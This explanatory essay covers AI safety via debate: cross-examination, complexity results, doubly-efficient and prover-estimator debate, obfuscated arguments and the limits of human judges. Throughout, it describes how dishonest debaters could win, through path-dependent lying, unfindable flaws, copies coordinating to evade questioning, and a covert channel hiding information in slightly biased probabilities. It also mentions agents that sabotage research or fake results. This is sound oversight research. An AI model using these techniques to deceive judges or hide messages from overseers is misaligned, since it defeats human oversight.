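Suppose the iceberg weighs 9 kilograms, so it displaces 9 litres of water with or without the air. Before the air escapes, the part below the waterline might be 6 litres of ice and 3 litres of air. Afterwards it is 9 litres of ice. The trick is that "its displacement increases" is true of the ice, which goes from 6 litres to 9, but false of the whole iceberg. The tub would overflow only if the whole iceberg's displacement increased.

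If Bob disputes the increase, Alice can say she meant the ice. If he disputes the overflow, she can say she meant the ice and air together. Bob can try to explain that she has changed her meaning, but he has to do it in a few lines, to a judge who has only just learned about displacement. Barnes and colleagues found that such explanations sometimes worked but not reliably, and they expected the problem to get much worse with more difficult concepts.

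If a term had only two readings, Bob could ask Alice which one she means before deciding what to dispute. But many terms have more readings than a short debate can rule out. For example, "displacement due to the iceberg" could refer to the ice's volume, its weight, or even the air it pushes aside. However Bob phrases his question, Alice may still have two readings left to choose from.

### Cross-examination step by step

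Barnes first considered having debaters write down in advance every claim they might need. She told Filan that this was hopeless because a debate can go in too many directions, especially when an opponent is looking for a question the list does not cover. Chelsea Voss, in conversation with Christiano, suggested questioning an earlier copy of the opponent instead.

If Bob wants to know what Alice meant, he picks a claim, objection or cross-examination answer she wrote earlier and asks about it in at most 200 characters. The system makes a copy of Alice as she was immediately after writing that passage, and the copy answers in at most 200 characters. The copy doesn't know which part of her argument Bob went on to dispute, so it can't pick the meaning that suits the dispute.

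Bob may put the same question to a moderate number of copies of the debater he is examining, perhaps ten, which cannot communicate with each other. He then chooses one answer to show the judge, along with the question and the debater's name. This exchange replaces an argument from Bob, so he gives up some of his own space to use it. The judge spends no time on the answers Bob doesn't show.

In the iceberg debate, Bob would ask whether "the iceberg's displacement" means the volume of ice and air below the waterline, or only of ice. What he does next depends on the answer Alice's copies usually give:

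- If they say only the ice, Bob disputes the inference. More ice below the waterline does not mean that the tub overflows, because the total may not have changed.
- If they say ice and air, Bob disputes the claim that the iceberg sinks lower and displaces more. The air does not sink, it escapes.
- If they refuse to answer or say that neither reading is right, Bob rephrases the question to meet their complaint. If they still won't commit themselves, he shows the judge an evasive answer.

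Alice might also let her copies answer at random. Repeated questions are meant to catch this. If each copy has a one in five chance of contradicting what Alice says in the main debate, ten questions produce at least one contradiction in 89% of debates. But letting the opponent pick the worst of ten answers can also hurt an honest debater. One who misspeaks in 2% of answers would give the opponent something to quote in about 18% of debates.

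Barnes and colleagues are confident about the two cases in which the copies commit themselves, but only hopeful about the case in which they evade. They argue that Alice must say something specific to make a case at all, and that if her copy has refused to endorse a statement, Bob can quote the refusal when she later relies on it. They also have a proof that cross-examination extends the problems debate can settle from PSPACE to NEXP. Based on several worked examples, they write that cross-examination "seems to help" in practice.

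Their shorter illustration is another count of primes. Alice claims there are nine primes up to 20, when there are eight. As the debate narrows, she claims five up to 10, when there are four, and then two "between 5 and 10". Bob asks an earlier copy of her to restate "between" in mathematical signs, and the copy says it means greater than 5 and at most 10. That range contains only one prime, 7, so Bob disputes the claim. If the copy had included 5, the claim would have been true, but Alice would have counted 5 twice, once in each half of the range, and Bob would have disputed the addition. In the version by Irving and colleagues, every range was exact, so Alice could not have exploited an ambiguous "between".

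### What to do when the debater is a person

Researchers can save an AI model's earlier state and question it later. They can't do this with people, so Barnes and colleagues proposed two substitutes to use with their human debaters.

One approach relies on good faith. If Alice gives an answer that Bob did not expect, the debate goes back to the round he was asking about. Alice confirms her answer and they continue from there, but Bob can make different choices now that he knows what she meant. If the debate then ends without another return, both sides could predict every answer that mattered, much as if they had committed to their answers at the start. A losing debater could abuse this by going back repeatedly so that the debate never finishes. Barnes and Christiano later advised debaters to tell each other as much as possible beforehand about how they would answer.

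The other substitute uses teams of two. Alice and Bob debate while their partners wait outside. The debaters can write notes explaining what they mean, which both of them see but the judge does not. If Bob suspects that Alice has adapted an answer to later events, he can challenge it. Alice's partner then reads the debate only up to the passage in question and answers independently. Next, Bob's partner reads the whole debate and both answers, and guesses which one came from Alice's partner. If the guess is right, Bob's team wins. The idea is that an answer shaped by later events will look different from one written without knowledge of them.

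The team had not tested this version, and readers who commented on the write-up soon found problems with it. Bob's partner can guess right half the time without evidence. A dishonest debater with a 10% chance of persuading the judge should therefore challenge any answer, even if a wrong guess means losing, because the challenge raises the chance of winning to 50%. A challenge also lets the challenger's partner read the whole debate, which gives that team a second informed member. If the rules allowed only one challenge per debate, the dishonest team could use it early so that the honest team could not. It was also unclear what should happen if the two answers were the same.

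One reader suggested yes-or-no questions instead, with Alice's team losing at once if she and her partner disagreed, so nobody would need to guess. But the partners could agree to always answer yes, unless someone randomly reversed the question's wording. Bob could also ask something so obscure that two honest partners would probably disagree. Another reader pointed out that yes-or-no questions would catch fewer tricks. The later version in *Debate update* dropped the guessing. In that version, a teammate who has read only as far as the original statement answers the cross-examination questions directly, which gives debaters a reason to leave clear notes.

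### Testing the rules against outsiders

In *Looking for adversarial collaborators to test our Debate protocol* (August 2020), Barnes invited people to play the dishonest side against trained honest debaters. She wanted volunteers who were good at physics, "very good at argumentation and deception", and convinced that a dishonest strategy could win. Judges now had five minutes for the final round. If the volunteers failed, the team planned to recruit more people or offer prizes for dishonest wins.

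The team had also become stricter about who could judge. Barnes and Christiano accepted people who answered all five questions in a critical-reasoning test correctly but got at least one easy physics problem wrong, so that judges would be attentive without knowing the subject. To keep debates from turning into arguments over the wording of a problem, debaters could ask another person questions about it. This person knew no more physics than the judge and saw neither the debate nor the official answer. But by December, dishonest debaters could often make long false arguments in which the honest debater could not find the error, and none of the new rules solved that.

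Michael and colleagues later adopted parts of the rule set. They told their AI debaters to build arguments from sub-claims and to concede or challenge objections, but never to concede their original answer. They also let debaters ignore objections, relying on the opponent to repeat important ones. This again allows some of the evasion that Barnes and colleagues had tried to remove.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes cross-examination as erasing the opponent's memory of the current debate and asking whether a given statement is true or false. This is narrower than the original procedure, which allowed any question of up to 200 characters, and the questioner has to be more careful. If Bob asks Alice's copies whether the iceberg's displacement increases, they can all say yes without specifying which meaning of "displacement" they intend, so he has to ask whether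 the displacement includes the air.

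## What cross-examination adds in theory, and where it can fail

In an ordinary debate, Alice remembers everything she has said and can fit each new statement to the earlier ones. A copy of her from the start of the debate can't do this, because it doesn't know what she has said since. Barnes and colleagues claim that this loss of memory extends the class of problems a debate can settle from PSPACE to NEXP, if the debaters have unlimited computing power.

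NP is the class of yes-or-no problems where evidence for a "yes" is quick to check. NEXP is a scaled-up version in which the evidence can be exponentially long and take exponential time to check. For a question of 100 characters, the evidence might run to 2^100 characters, far more than anyone could write down.

Debates without cross-examination can't go beyond PSPACE, because a computer could work out who should win by searching the possible transcripts one at a time, using only enough memory for the current one. This method fails once debaters can question copies. A copy isn't told which transcript it belongs to, so it must give the same answer in many of them, and a computer that looks at one transcript at a time can't enforce that.

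### A computation too large to show the judge

Suppose Alice and Bob disagree about the result of a program that runs for 2^40 steps, about a trillion. The program's state is everything in its memory at a given step. If states are short, Alice can write out the state at the halfway point and Bob can name the half that contains the error. They repeat this as they did in the prime count, and after 40 halvings the judge only has to check one step.

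Now suppose each state is a string of a million binary digits, and the judge can read only a few thousand characters. Alice has to summarise, so she might say that the halfway state contains 500,000 ones, which is true of a vast number of states. If Bob disputes the first half, she means a state that the program can reach from the start, but if he disputes the second half, she means one that leads to her false result. No state fits both descriptions, but Bob can't show this to the judge.

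In the version by Barnes and colleagues, Bob can still choose a useful question in the first round. The start and the claimed end are both fixed, so one halfway state follows from the start and a different one leads to the claimed end. Bob asks Alice for a digit on which the two states differ, then disputes whichever half her answer contradicts. A round or two later, both ends of the disputed stretch are only summaries, and he no longer knows which digit to ask about.

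With cross-examination, Bob can ask a copy of Alice from before the first round for, say, digit 7,204 of the state at step 300 billion. The copy doesn't know which half he has disputed. Each digit is either 0 or 1, so her copies will give one answer at least as often as the other. Their most common answers together define a complete list of a trillion states, even though nobody has written it down.

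That list must contain a wrong step, because it starts correctly and ends in a false result. Bob finds that step and steers the debate to it with 40 choices. Alice must then tell the judge the few digits involved in it. If she gives the digits from the list, the judge sees that the step is wrong. If she changes one, Bob asks copies the same question until one gives the original digit, then shows the judge the contradiction.

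Bob can do this only if he can predict what Alice's copies will say. Barnes and colleagues assume he can, because the debaters are copies of the same model and so know the same things. A reader of their write-up objected that if two copies of one person each had a different puzzle to solve, neither would know what the other had worked out. Someone replied that the debaters could share their internal activations, the intermediate results of a model's computation, as well as their weights. This would let Bob see Alice's reasoning, but developers would have to build it in, because running the same model twice doesn't give either copy access to the other's activations.

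### Witnesses in separate rooms

Complexity theorists already knew that separating witnesses makes them easier to check. Around 1990, Adi Shamir proved that an efficient judge who questions one all-powerful witness can settle exactly the problems in PSPACE. László Babai, Lance Fortnow and Carsten Lund proved that with two witnesses who cannot communicate, the judge can settle exactly the problems in NEXP, a result written as MIP = NEXP (MIP stands for multi-prover interactive proofs).

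Suppose a short program describes a map with a trillion countries, and Alice claims that three colours are enough to colour it without giving any two neighbours the same colour. If the judge asks her for the colour of one country and then of its neighbour, she can choose the second colour to suit the first. Two copies of Alice in separate rooms, each asked about one of the countries, can't do that. To be sure their answers won't conflict, they must both follow the same colouring, and if the claim is false, every colouring gives some pair of neighbours the same colour.

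*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Google DeepMind's 2025 plan, calls Alice's trick path-dependent lying. A dishonest debater claims a statement is true when the debate takes one path through the tree of possible arguments and false when it takes another. DeepMind's version of cross-examination puts the copy's answer back into the main debate and penalizes a debater who later contradicts it.

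The judge in the MIP theorem doesn't have Bob's help. If only one pair of neighbours clashes, random questions about neighbours will almost never find it. The proof solves this by having the witnesses encode their evidence algebraically, so that a single error affects most of the answers. In a debate, Bob looks for the clash and asks about those two countries.

An opponent matters even more when the judge relies on human opinion. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) points out that Shamir's theorem and related results are false for computations that consult a black box, a source of answers whose workings nobody can inspect. One example is a person deciding whether a contract clause is fair. Checking these computations can still be efficient if the witnesses compete.

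### Debaters with limited computing power

Bob needs unlimited computing power to find one wrong step in a trillion, or one clash on the map. Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, doubted that the NEXP result matters much in practice, because no model will have unlimited power and the practical difference between reaching NP and reaching NEXP may be very small.

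Brown-Cohen and colleagues pursued a more modest goal, doubly-efficient debate. An honest debater needs only polynomial time, the judge needs far less, and the honest debater wins even against a liar with unlimited computing power. They also count how often the judge must consult a person, since that takes the most resources. Only the judge consults people, while the debaters predict what those people would say.

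They define a debate with cross-examination as one in which both debaters and the judge can question independent copies of either debater, and the copies can't communicate. The judge may also read selected parts of the transcript instead of all of it. With language models, a developer can run several copies or delete the earlier messages from one model's context.

Their basic protocol has three steps:

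1. Alice writes out the whole computation.
2. Bob names a step that he says is wrong and the earlier entries it depends on.
3. The judge reads those entries and checks that one step. Alice wins if it is right, and Bob wins if it is wrong.

Bob can run the computation himself, so he can name a wrong step exactly when Alice has not computed honestly.

Without cross-examination, the debaters use the halving method, and the judge has to read every state Alice writes down. The table shows how the resources needed grow. *T* is the number of steps in the computation, *S* is the memory it uses, and *l* is the length of a question put to a person. *K*, explained below, measures how sensitive the result is to small errors.

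| Protocol | Work for an honest debater | Work for the judge | Questions to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without cross-examination | *T* log *T* | *S* log *T* | A fixed number |
| With cross-examination | *T* log *T* | *l* log *T* | A fixed number |
| With cross-examination, when people's answers vary | *K*² *T* log *T* | *K*² + *l* log *T* | In proportion to *K*² |

For a computation of a million steps that uses 100,000 digits of memory and includes 1,000-digit questions to people, the judge does about 2 million operations without cross-examination and 20,000 with it, ignoring constant factors. The debaters do about 20 million either way. Cross-examination therefore cuts the judge's work by a factor of 100 here, but it would save very little on a task that needs hardly any memory.

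The saving comes from the judge reading only part of the transcript. Alice commits to the whole computation by writing it out before Bob chooses a step, so nobody has to question a copy of her. When the computation is too long to write down, as in the trillion-state example, copies are needed to hold her to her answers. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) analyses selective reading in debates between all-powerful debaters, and counts only the digits that the judge checks, however long the transcript is.

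### When people disagree about a step

The basic protocol assumes that people always give the same answer to the same question. Brown-Cohen and colleagues drop this assumption in a second protocol, which they illustrate with a review of studies on whether caffeine helps students learn. Alice has to leave out studies with clear flaws. She estimates a 75% chance that a person would see such a flaw in one study. If Bob thinks the estimate is wrong, he stops the debate and the judge puts the question to human raters. Alice wins if the share of raters who see a flaw is close enough to 75%.

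If Bob accepts Alice's estimate, they decide at random whether the study counts as flawed, using her estimate as the probability. Neither debater can be allowed to control the draw, so here the protocol does question copies. A copy of each debater names a number between 0 and 1 without seeing the other's. The protocol adds the two numbers and keeps the part after the decimal point. If the copies name 0.6 and 0.7, the result is 0.3, which is below Alice's estimate of 0.75, so the study counts as flawed. The result is random as long as one of the numbers is. If the copies named their numbers in turn, the second could choose the outcome.

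*K* limits how much the final answer can change when people's probabilities change slightly. The number of human judgements grows with *K*² but not with the length of the computation. For *K* = 1, the protocol's formula still has the judge collect about 20 million opinions on the disputed step. The proof only requires some fixed number, so a practical version could presumably use far fewer. The honest side wins at least 60% of the time, and repeating the debate and taking the majority result raises that figure.

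These protocols cover only work that a person could in principle check step by step. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) describes this smaller class of problems as a tradeoff for no longer assuming unlimited computing power. Debaters must also predict human judgements very accurately, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues concede that this requirement may be too demanding.

Debaters may also exploit questions that people reliably get wrong, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues listed as an open problem in slides presenting the work in 2024. Checking only a single step makes this worse, because the whole verdict can depend on one such question. According to *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, all earlier theoretical work on debate treats human judgement as a black box, so none of it can use knowledge of where people tend to go wrong.

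### The arithmetic of asking again

In the trillion-state example, Bob catches a change of story by asking the same question repeatedly. How well this works depends on how consistent the copies are. At the illustrative rates used for the trial debates, dishonest copies contradict themselves in 20% of answers and honest ones in 2%. The chance of at least one contradiction in *n* answers is then 1 − 0.8^*n* for the dishonest debater and 1 − 0.98^*n* for the honest one.

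Asking more copies catches more liars, but slips by honest debaters add up too. It would help to require two contradictions before the judge takes any notice:

| Copies asked | Dishonest debater: one or more contradictions | Honest debater: one or more | Dishonest debater: two or more | Honest debater: two or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 67% | 10% | 26% | 0.4% |
| 10 | 89% | 18% | 62% | 1.6% |
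| 50 | Over 99.9% | 64% | Over 99.9% | 26% |

With ten copies, a single contradiction is about five times as likely to come from the dishonest debater as from the honest one, and two or more contradictions are almost 40 times as likely to. Under the rules of Barnes and colleagues, though, the judge sees only one of the answers. Showing all ten would take at most 2,000 characters and would let the judge tell whether a debater contradicts itself regularly or only made an isolated mistake.

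The calculation also assumes that copies make mistakes independently. They are the same model reading the same question, so a confusing question may cause several honest copies to make mistakes at once, and the second contradiction would then add little evidence.

### Evasion, coordination and delay

In the mathematical game, a copy must answer 0 or 1, but in a real debate it can refuse by saying that the question is badly framed. Barnes and colleagues suggest quoting the refusal to the judge. This works against a debater who needs the statement later, but less well against one who has already made the point and wants to keep it vague. The judge also can't punish every refusal, because some questions really are badly framed and an honest debater should say so.

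Barnes and colleagues also suspect that the game has no equilibrium, meaning that whatever strategies the two sides choose, at least one side would want to change. A dishonest Alice wants to be unpredictable to Bob, but her copies must predict one another's answers or they will contradict each other. Since Bob is the same model, he can predict whatever they can.

They compare this to rock-paper-scissors between two teams of two, in which all four players are copies of one another. Teammates lose if they play different moves, and they can't agree on a move in secret. If both always play rock, their opponents know this and play paper. If each chooses at random, they play different moves two times in three. In the ordinary game, a player can avoid being predicted by choosing at random, and the minmax theorem guarantees an equilibrium because players can do this. Separated copies cannot act on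 the same random choice. Models trained on such a game might keep changing strategy without settling on one.

The objection applies mainly to liars. Honest copies don't need a secret agreement, because each can work out the true answer. In the protocols of Brown-Cohen and colleagues, the honest strategy does well against every possible opponent, so an honest debater gains nothing by being unpredictable. They prove that this strategy exists, but not that training would find it.

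Dishonest copies may coordinate without communicating, because they share the same weights and may all arrive at the same false story. A question can also reveal what happened later in the debate. A copy asked "does the displacement include the air?" can guess that the debate now depends on the air.

One intended outcome of cross-examination is a consistent false story with a flaw that Bob can attack, but he has to know where the flaw is. In *LM vs LM* (2023), one model questioned another about a factual claim, with ChatGPT and GPT-3 asking six or seven questions on average. Some false claims survived, possibly because the questioned model held many false beliefs that fitted together, so there was no inconsistency to find. If both debaters come from the same model, Bob may hold the same false beliefs as Alice.

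Barnes and colleagues also suggest that a losing debater could use cross-examination to delay or confuse the debate and force a draw. They expect such tricks to show up in trials, and would then look for rules against them. A draw is impossible in the protocols of Brown-Cohen and colleagues, because the number of rounds is limited and Alice wins unless Bob shows that a step is wrong. This is fair to Bob as long as he can rerun the computation, but he can't do that with the long false arguments that defeated honest debaters in the trials. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* lists these arguments as a problem that cross-examination doesn't solve.

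### Hidden messages in honest debates

All of these objections concern debaters who might win by lying. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) examines a debater who argues for the right answer, wins, and also conveys information that nobody asked for. In a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe, for example, Alice can prove that it is while choosing evidence that suggests neglected maintenance was to blame.

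The analysis uses the protocol for varying human answers. Alice reports every probability slightly too high if some hidden fact is true, and slightly too low if it is false. Bob can only challenge errors large enough to stand out from the noise in his own estimates. With *K* = 1, Alice can shift each figure by up to about 0.04 percentage points with almost no effect on her chance of winning. The information in the transcript about the hidden fact grows with the number of steps multiplied by the square of the shift.

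At the largest safe shift, a channel like this would need on the order of six million steps to reveal one yes-or-no fact, ignoring constant factors. Holland and colleagues also measure what the judge's view of the debate contains, whether or not a judge would notice it. A debater who chooses among true arguments, as in the bridge example, could probably reveal much more in far fewer steps, but their theorems don't cover that case.

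They propose letting Bob, the cross-examiner, also challenge Alice for drifting in one direction over many recent steps, even if no single estimate is far enough off to dispute. A window of 256 steps is enough to catch the largest shift that was previously safe from challenge. A debater who shifts that much then wins less than 1% of the time, while one who reports without bias still wins at least 60%. Catching a shift half as large takes a window four times as long. The debaters do no extra sampling in each round, but the judge has to check the whole window instead of one step.

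### Attempts with language models

It is unclear whether anyone has run a full debate in which language models question earlier copies of each other. *Cross-Examiner* (2025) describes a system that automates part of the procedure. Given a multiple-choice question and a model's answer and explanation, the system breaks the question and explanation into short subject-predicate-object statements, such as "Sikh person, was, giving information". It uses these statements to write yes-or-no questions, along with the answers the model should give if it stands by its explanation. A separate checker compares the model's actual answers with the expected ones.

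This tests whether a model's explanation agrees with its other answers, which is close to what Bob wants to know about Alice. But the system has no opponent who gains from finding a contradiction, and no judge to decide how the contradiction affects the debated question. The questioned model isn't rewarded for hiding an inconsistency, so the results can't show how well cross-examination would work on a debater trained to win.

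## Which questions debate should and should not be able to settle

Cross-examination and the other rules can only bring out what the debaters know and can explain. Whether that is enough for a correct verdict depends on the debated question. Barnes and colleagues wanted six properties in a test question:

1. Intelligent, attentive judges often get it wrong, but debaters reliably get it right.
2. The experimenters understand the problem fairly well.
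3. No single, simple argument settles it.
4. It needs little formal mathematics.
5. The debaters know the answer because they understand the problem, not just because they have observed the result.
6. To anyone who understands the problem, one answer is clearly right.

Some of these properties matter only for the experiment. Debate can't help judges who already know the answer, and experimenters need to understand the physics to tell which claims were false. The team avoided heavy mathematics because they were already fairly confident that debate would work there and wanted to study fuzzier reasoning.

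The last two properties reveal more about the limits of debate itself. The team dropped a question about the odd behaviour of a slinky, a coiled spring toy. Videos show clearly what it does, but neither the debaters nor the experimenters could find a convincing explanation. A debater who knows only what the video shows can't break the answer into smaller claims for the judge to check. Much of what AI models learn may be like this, because they learn from patterns in data. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) makes the related objection that work on overseeing AI generally assumes there is some way to certify an answer, and argues that such work should centre on learning instead.

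Other questions turned out to be underspecified. While preparing arguments for the wrong answer, the team found a reasonable case for it. They hoped to fix such questions by changing the set-up. The answer to the floating ice cube question, for example, depends on whether the water is salty. In salt water the level rises slightly as the ice melts, because fresh meltwater takes up more room than the salt water the ice displaced. Experimenters can reword or drop a question like this, but a developer who uses debate on real work has less freedom to do so.

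### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

The honest debater can still lose on a question that has all six properties, because the dishonest debater can give an obfuscated argument. This is a long, false argument that both debaters know is flawed, even though neither can find the flaw.

Barnes ran into this problem while playing both sides of a debate about water squirting from two pipes. She was confident that without friction both jets would reach equally far, since otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. But an argument from Bernoulli's principle (pressure is lower where a fluid flows faster) seemed to show that one jet would go further. She was fairly sure this argument was wrong but couldn't say where. The judge might have found the perpetual motion argument more convincing, but that would have meant weighing two large arguments against each other, which debate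 is supposed to make unnecessary.

Suppose Alice supports a wrong answer with 100 steps, of which 99 are true and one is false, and neither debater knows which. If Bob disputes a step at random, he has a 1% chance of picking the false one. Otherwise, the judge checks a true step and Alice wins. Bob can insist that there is a mistake somewhere, but a dishonest Bob could say the same about an honest 100-step argument. When the disputed step turns out to be true, the judge can't tell the two cases apart. Trusting every argument that survives a challenge would reward Alice's trick, but distrusting all long arguments would mean rejecting honest ones too.

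Alice can construct such an argument without knowing where its flaw is. To defend a false claim F, she picks a statement A that both debaters consider 50% likely, then asserts "A" and "if A, then F". Exactly one of these is false. When Bob disputes one, she splits it in two with a slightly more careful version of the same trick. After seven splits, the debate could have ended in any of 128 places, only one of which contains a false statement, so Bob finds it less than 1% of the time.

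A long argument is a problem for debate when a few errors can make its conclusion false and the honest debater can't locate them. Barnes and colleagues describe a counting debate in which the debaters can count small blocks exactly but have to estimate anything larger. Suppose the full range contains 1,024 blocks and Alice's total is too high by eight. She spreads the excess evenly, so Bob can't tell which half to dispute and has to pick at random, and each pick excludes about half of the remaining errors. Ten picks narrow the range to one block, which contains an error less than 1% of the time. If her false total had required errors in a quarter of the blocks, he would have caught her in a quarter of debates.

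Search questions are an extreme case. Suppose Alice and Bob debate whether any string of 40 binary digits passes a certain test, and exactly one does. Bob has a sound general argument that one exists, but he doesn't know the string itself (the witness). Alice claims that no string starting with 0 passes and that no string starting with 1 passes. She then splits whichever claim Bob disputes in the same way, by the next digit. Bob has to guess at every split, so his chance of reaching the witness is about one in a trillion.

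*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* gives a real example. A quick test can show that a large number is not prime without revealing its factors, and nobody knows an efficient way to find them. Alice, one of the debaters, claims that such a number is prime, divides the range of possible factors into intervals, and says that none of them contains a factor. Both debaters can run the test and see that she is wrong, but neither can say which interval contains a factor.

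Cross-examination doesn't help here, because it works by catching a debater who changes her story, and Alice doesn't need to change hers. Each copy of her says there is no factor in whichever interval it is asked about. Her story is false, but neither Bob nor her copies can find the flaw in it. Doubly-efficient debate avoids the problem by having Alice write out her entire argument, so it only works for arguments short enough to write down.

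### Prover-estimator debate

*Avoiding Obfuscation* proposes a different division of labour. Alice, the prover, breaks a claim into parts. Bob, the estimator, says how likely each part is to be true, so he no longer has to locate the flaw. The debate proceeds as follows:

1. Alice answers the debated question yes or no, and Bob gives the probability that the answer is yes. Alice receives a small starting reward, which on average is larger the more Bob's probability favours her answer.
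2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too low, too high or about right. She then breaks the claim into a few subclaims.
3. Bob gives a probability for every combination of true and false subclaims. The system draws one combination at random, using these probabilities, and works out whether the main claim would hold.
4. The system compares the result with Bob's earlier probability for the main claim. Alice gains if she predicted the direction of the difference correctly and loses if she got it wrong. Bob loses whatever she gains.
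5. Alice picks a subclaim for the next round, and they repeat the process from step 2.
6. In the last round, a person judges the remaining claim, and the system compares that judgement with Bob's probability.

In the earlier argument with one false step in 100, Bob says that exactly one step is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one, so every step has a 99% chance of being true. Alice picks a step and says that 99% is too low. Up to a constant scale factor, she gains 0.01 if the step is true and loses 0.99 if it is false. Over 100 such debates she would expect to gain 0.99 and lose 0.99, so her trick earns her nothing on average.

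Bob has to say how the steps depend on each other because his figures must fit his view of the main claim. If he treated the steps as independent, all 100 would be true in about 37% of draws, and Alice could exploit the conflict with his statement that the main claim is false. If he says that exactly one step is false, the main claim fails in every draw.

Bob can also lie by calling a true claim unlikely. If Alice is honest and knows the answers to all the subclaims, she picks the one where his probability is furthest from the truth. Bob can keep lying until a person judges the last claim, or he can start telling the truth earlier and contradict one of his previous probabilities. The possible rewards grow each round, so Alice gains more when he is caught than she lost in earlier rounds.

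The proof shows that Bob can do this with only moderately more computing power than Alice, provided she uses few subclaims per round. His work grows with 8 to the power of the number of subclaims, which is 64 for two subclaims, 4,096 for four and about a billion for ten. But the proof only shows that a suitable Bob exists. Its method for constructing him requires the true answers, so training would have to find him some other way.

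The guarantee also holds only on average over many questions. Any single debate can still reward the wrong answer, so the method suits training debaters better than checking one important output.

### The stability assumption

Bob can use the same approach against an honest argument by casting a little doubt on every part of it. The protocol therefore works only for claims that can withstand small doubts, a condition called stability. Suppose each subclaim has at most a probability ε of coming out wrong. The main claim is ρ-stable if its probability of coming out wrong is at most ρ times ε. A smaller ρ means a more stable claim.

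*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* gives the example of whether most studies of a drug show that it works. If eight of 12 studies are favourable, Bob has to overturn two to remove the majority. To spread this doubt evenly over the eight, he has to give each a 25% chance of being wrong. Errors of that size are enough to change the conclusion every time, so ρ is 4. Alice can gain a lot from errors that large.

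Mathematical proofs are usually unstable because the conclusion depends on every line. Suppose Alice gives a correct proof of 100 lines. Bob can claim that exactly one line is wrong but that he doesn't know which. He is off by only one percentage point on each line, but the theorem fails in every draw, so ρ is 100. An honest Bob would give the same probabilities for the obfuscated argument, so the protocol can't distinguish the two cases and rejects both arguments.

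This errs on the side of safety, since instability makes some true claims lose. Alice also needs only one stable way to break up a claim. Stability also reduces the number of debates needed for training. With ρ at 4 and five rounds, developers would need roughly 4 to the power of five, or about 1,000, debates before training has a useful signal. If Bob instead challenged one of ten subclaims at random in each round, he would need about 100,000 debates on average to catch a single hidden flaw.

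Barnes and colleagues expected debate to work well for formal mathematics, but prover-estimator debate handles it badly. Debaters could get around this by proving mathematical subclaims in Lean, a language in which computers can check proofs, and using prover-estimator debate for the rest. That would work only if debaters can separate the two kinds of claim cleanly.

The theory is still changing. A July 2026 revision of *Avoiding Obfuscation* corrects an error in its main theorem caused by the original definition of stability. It also suggests that guarantees which hold only on average may be unavoidable. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* has since introduced a simpler protocol with worst-case guarantees, in which honesty is the best strategy whatever the opponent does. The protocol covers the same class of stable problems, so mathematical proofs remain difficult.

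### When the judge can take in only a few facts

Even debaters who know every relevant fact may not have time to present enough of them. Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, study this with a model in which the world is a long list of features. The answer to the debated question is a number from 0 to 1, such as the probability that a machine works, and it depends on some of these features.

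The debaters know all the features. They give their answers simultaneously, then take turns revealing one feature each. After *N* rounds, the judge forms a belief based on the 2*N* revealed features, and the debater whose answer is closer to that belief wins. Debaters don't lie about features, because the opponent would point out the lie and the judge can check one feature.

If the answer depends on at most *N* features, the correct answer wins, because either debater can reveal all of them alone. If it depends on even one more, the winning answer is as wrong as possible in the worst case.

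Some questions are unfair to one side. Suppose a machine works only if all ten of its parts work. All ten do, but the judge initially gives each part a 50% chance of working. Over three rounds, Alice shows the judge that three parts work, while Bob, who argues that the machine is broken, offers no relevant evidence. Seven parts are still unknown, so the judge puts the chance that the machine works at 1 in 128.

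Other questions leave the outcome open until the end. Suppose the question is whether an odd number of switches are on, and the judge expects any switch nobody has mentioned to be off. Each time a debater reveals another switch that is on, the judge goes from being nearly certain of one answer to being nearly certain of the other, so whoever speaks last can win.

A dishonest debater can also stall with objections that sound fatal but have a good answer. In a three-round debate, three such objections use up all of Alice's turns. A single objection may use them all up if it takes several facts to answer.

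Kovařík and Carey suggest using the speaking order to detect unreliable debates. If reversing the order changes the debaters' rewards a lot, the debate is probably not tracking the truth. Suppose the judge ends up at 80% when Alice has the last word and at 40% when Bob does. Any answer from 40% to 80% is then optimal for the debaters to give, so the winning answer could be wrong by 20 percentage points or more.

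This check would reveal the problem with the switches but not the one with the machine, because a debate can be unreliable even when the order makes no difference. Alice can show only three working parts whether she speaks first or second, so the judge is equally wrong both times.

Debates do better when the evidence consists of independent points for and against, as when someone chooses a car. The order then makes no difference, and each side presents its strongest points. If debaters start with these, the designer can stop the debate as soon as the losing side can no longer catch up. But the judge can still be wrong about how strong the whole case is. Say the judge starts at 50%, Alice has five equally strong points that each double the odds, and Bob has three that each halve them. All the evidence together gives a probability of 80%, but after three rounds the points presented cancel out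 and the judge is still at 50%.

Questions also suit debate when some features matter much more than others. Kovařík and Carey consider a case in which each feature can affect the answer at most half as much as the one before, and each argument reveals one binary digit of a feature. In a simple version, the error is at most an eighth of the scale after nine rounds and a sixteenth after 16, so the judge gets close to the right answer long before learning everything. As with stability, it helps if small errors about the facts cause only small errors in the answer.

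The model probably understates how well debate would work for the machine, because its judge ignores that debaters choose what to reveal. A better judge would reason that Bob would have shown a broken part if there were one, much as Glazer and Rubinstein's judge learns from what a debater leaves out. The model also doesn't let debaters make general claims. If Alice could assert that all ten parts work, Bob would have to name a broken one or lose. Kovařík and Carey consider such commitments critical to debate's success. These commitments save Alice a lot of time, but Bob again has to find the flaw.

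### Human judgement and questions of value

All of these designs ultimately rely on someone judging a small claim correctly. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) ask what a developer would have to show before relying on such judgments. A safety case sets out a developer's reasons and evidence for believing that a system is safe to use in a particular setting. Their safety case concerns an AI agent that does AI research inside a company and might sabotage that research, for instance by faking results. The developer trains the agent through prover-estimator debate.

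The sketch covers conceptual and empirical questions about AI research and excludes any that involve value judgements. For these questions, the systematic error in human judgement must stay below some limit, and so must the error of the AI model that imitates human judges during training. Random mistakes should cancel out over many debates, but shared mistakes do not. If 70% of people make the same mistake about a claim, asking more people only makes the wrong verdict more certain, and a debater in training can learn to steer debates towards such claims.

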